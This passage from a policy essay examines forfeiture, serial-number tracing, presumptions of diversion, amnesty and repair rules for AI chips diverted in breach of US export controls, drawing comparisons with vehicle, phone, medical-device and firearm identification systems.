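Forfeiture is the legal process by which a government takes ownership of seized property. Any property that officials seize under US export law can be forfeited. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence, or bring a civil case against the goods themselves without convicting anyone.

An innocent owner may still lose the equipment. A law passed in 2000 makes the government prove its case on the balance of probabilities in most federal civil forfeitures, and lets owners keep their property if they can prove they did not know of the crime. But that law excludes customs forfeitures and forfeitures under a 1917 statute on illegal exports, which BIS lists among its forfeiture powers. The protection for an innocent buyer of a diverted server would therefore depend on which statute prosecutors used.

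American officials can seize goods only where they have authority. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash inside the United States. The Department of Justice alleges that Benlin Yuan directed discussions about inventing a story to get detained equipment released. Anyone who claims seized servers has to explain where they came from, which discourages false claims but is difficult for honest buyers without invoices.

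For the rack in Johor, Malaysian law would matter more. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers at the country's main airport seized 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, after an inspection on 15 October. The shipper had declared them as electric components and lacked the permit Malaysia requires for exporting or transshipping powerful American AI chips. A rack already running in a Malaysian data centre would need that permit only if someone tried to send it abroad.

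### What makes people show a number

Other industries also number their products, but the numbers are most useful when an owner regularly has to show them to get something.

| Product | Identifier | When someone has to show it | Closest event for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN) | Registration for road use, and transfer of ownership | None |
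| Mobile phone | 15-digit IMEI number | Connection to a network | Connection to Nvidia's tracking or attestation service |
| Medical device | Unique device identifier | Sale, some implant operations, recalls | Warranty repair |
| Firearm | Serial number | Sale by a licensed dealer, or a police trace | First sale |

Vehicles have the strongest system, because owners must register a car to drive it on public roads and police can check its VIN against the registration at the roadside. The owner of an AI server, however, can run it for years inside a private building without showing its serial number to any official.

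A phone sends its IMEI to the mobile network when it connects, so an operator can block a phone on a list of stolen devices. Turkey also cuts off phones from abroad after 120 days unless the owner registers them. AI chips don't need a public network to work, and Nvidia's tracking requirement covers only some of its customers. A licence that a chip must renew to keep running would work much more like the phone system.

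Medical devices show the limits of identifiers that nobody has to scan. In the United States, the identifier usually has one part for the model and another for the production batch or individual unit, and the public database contains only the model part. Manufacturers have to trace patients for certain high-risk devices, such as some implants, which works because hospitals record who receives an implant. For most other devices, a hospital may throw away the label with the packaging.

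The US system for firearms most resembles the way investigators trace chips today. There is no general federal register of gun owners, so when police recover a gun, federal officials ask the manufacturer which wholesaler received it, then follow the sales to the first retail buyer. Private sales after that may leave no record. Gun law is stricter than chip law in that knowingly possessing a gun with its serial number removed is a federal crime.

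"Ghost guns" are firearms that people assemble at home, often from kits without serial numbers. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, issued a rule treating some of these kits as firearms, so sellers had to get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The court decided only that the rule was valid on its face, because at least some kits met the legal definition of a firearm. Its application to particular products could still be disputed.

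The ATF rule required licensed dealers to put a serial number on any homemade gun they took into stock, but did not require people to mark guns they built for themselves. Chip regulators could similarly require refurbishers and resellers to read the built-in identifier of any unlabelled board, put it on a new label and record who supplied the board. This would add little work, since they already have to power on boards to test them. The requirement would not catch smugglers who avoid established dealers.

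Owners of AI chips also disclose serial numbers when they borrow money. Even those with something to hide may do so, because lenders want to know exactly which machines they can claim if a borrower defaults. Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Megaspeed's founder had used to raise money. Foreign investigators can't count on seeing such records, however.

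### Should missing papers count as proof of diversion?

A presumption of diversion would make the owner prove that an unlabelled rack was legal. Supporters can argue that owners can keep invoices more easily than investigators can reconstruct sales across several countries. Without the presumption, a smuggler benefits from destroying records.

BIS already uses something similar for one class of chips. In 2025 it announced that Chinese-designed chips such as certain Huawei Ascend processors had probably violated US export rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that this passed BIS's knowledge on to industry, so a company dealing in those chips can hardly claim ignorance. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes an exception for people who obtain a chip solely for technical analysis.

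A presumption based on missing labels would be much less accurate. In an invented example, 100 racks have no labels: 70 after repairs, 20 after ordinary resale, 2 after theft and 8 after diversion. Suppose the owner also lacks paperwork in 10 per cent of the repair cases, 40 per cent of the resales, all of the thefts and 95 per cent of the diversions. That leaves

7 + 8 + 2 + 7.6 = 24.6 racks

Only 7.6 of these, or 31 per cent, are diverted. A presumption would be wrong more than two times in three.

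Suppose investigators ask the first buyers where the racks went. If 80 per cent of first buyers in the diversion cases and 10 per cent in the other cases have no credible answer, about 7.8 racks remain, of which 78 per cent were diverted. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the state should have to trace a rack to its first buyer before the burden shifts to anyone. The first buyer should then have to explain what happened, since that company chose where to send the rack. A later owner who can identify its seller should not have to prove what happened before its own purchase.

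### Late registration

If a register of AI chips began tomorrow, many honest owners would have incomplete records. Late registration would let them declare their chips without penalty. Their declarations would also show investigators which companies had supplied chips without papers.

The United States did something comparable when it lifted its comprehensive embargo on Libya in April 2004. Libya then contained equipment that people might have imported illegally. BIS let others use and service the less sensitive items without a licence if they reported within 90 days everything they knew about how the items had arrived. More sensitive items needed a licence, which BIS favoured for civilian uses and generally refused for military ones. People who had taken part in the original illegal exports could not use the scheme. On these terms, an AI chip such as the H100 would have needed a licence.

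The Libyan scheme accompanied a change in policy, as the United States no longer wanted to keep most of those goods out of Libya. It still wants to keep advanced AI chips out of China, so an amnesty there would legalise the diversion that the controls exist to prevent. Few Chinese owners would have reason to give an American register their serial numbers. Late registration makes more sense in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where a chip can be legal despite poor paperwork.

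The main objection to an amnesty is that smugglers might expect another one later. Limiting it to chips made before a set date would reduce this risk, since owners could not pass off newer chips as old ones if the chips' identities could be matched to the foundry's records. Regulators should also require owners to name their suppliers. Otherwise, smugglers could use the scheme to make diverted chips look legitimate.

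Existing rules already give owners a narrower remedy. Anyone who discovers a violation can tell BIS and ask for permission to keep using or storing the item. Sending an unlawfully exported item back to the United States requires only a notification. The Johor operator could do either, but permission would not excuse any violation of its own.

### Refusing repairs and updates

General Prohibition Ten already bars a company from repairing a server that it knows was exported illegally. Regulators could go further and forbid repairs and software updates for any chip missing from a register. This would hurt large clusters most, because they need a steady supply of spare parts. Software is harder to withhold, because one legitimate customer can copy a driver to many machines.

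An automatic refusal could also deprive investigators of information, because a repair request is one of the few occasions when an owner voluntarily gives the maker a serial number. If owners learned that the maker would reject unregistered boards, those with something to hide would use independent workshops. Honest owners could be refused service because of a clerk's mistake, and tenants could be left on machines with known security flaws.

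A better rule would make the maker check every board that arrives for repair and report any it can't account for to BIS before doing any work. BIS could then decide whether to allow the repair. Security updates should have a general permission, since they help a smuggler only a little compared with the risk an unpatched device poses to other people on the network.

### Small and innocent owners

BIS treats a customer's residential address as a red flag only if the number of chips is inconsistent with personal use. It can also respond to a minor violation with a warning letter if the person acted in good faith, according to the penalty guidelines that CustomsMobile reproduces. A student who buys one second-hand accelerator online is therefore unlikely to face a serious penalty, but has no guarantee of keeping the device.

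Letting innocent owners keep diverted chips would be fairer to them but would help smugglers, because buyers would pay full price without asking questions. US vehicle law offers a compromise. The federal government can generally take a car or part whose identification number someone has removed, unless the part is already fitted to a car whose owner does not know the number is missing. A similar rule for AI hardware could protect the owner of a server if a repairer unknowingly fitted one diverted GPU in it, but not the buyer of an entire rack without labels.

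Whether strict treatment is fair also depends on whether buyers can check what they are buying. A used-car buyer can look up the VIN to see whether the car has been reported stolen, but someone buying a used AI accelerator has no public database to consult. Nvidia's attestation service only confirms that the chip is genuine. Until regulators or manufacturers provide a way to check for reported thefts and diversions, it would be unfair to take a small owner's chip without compensation.
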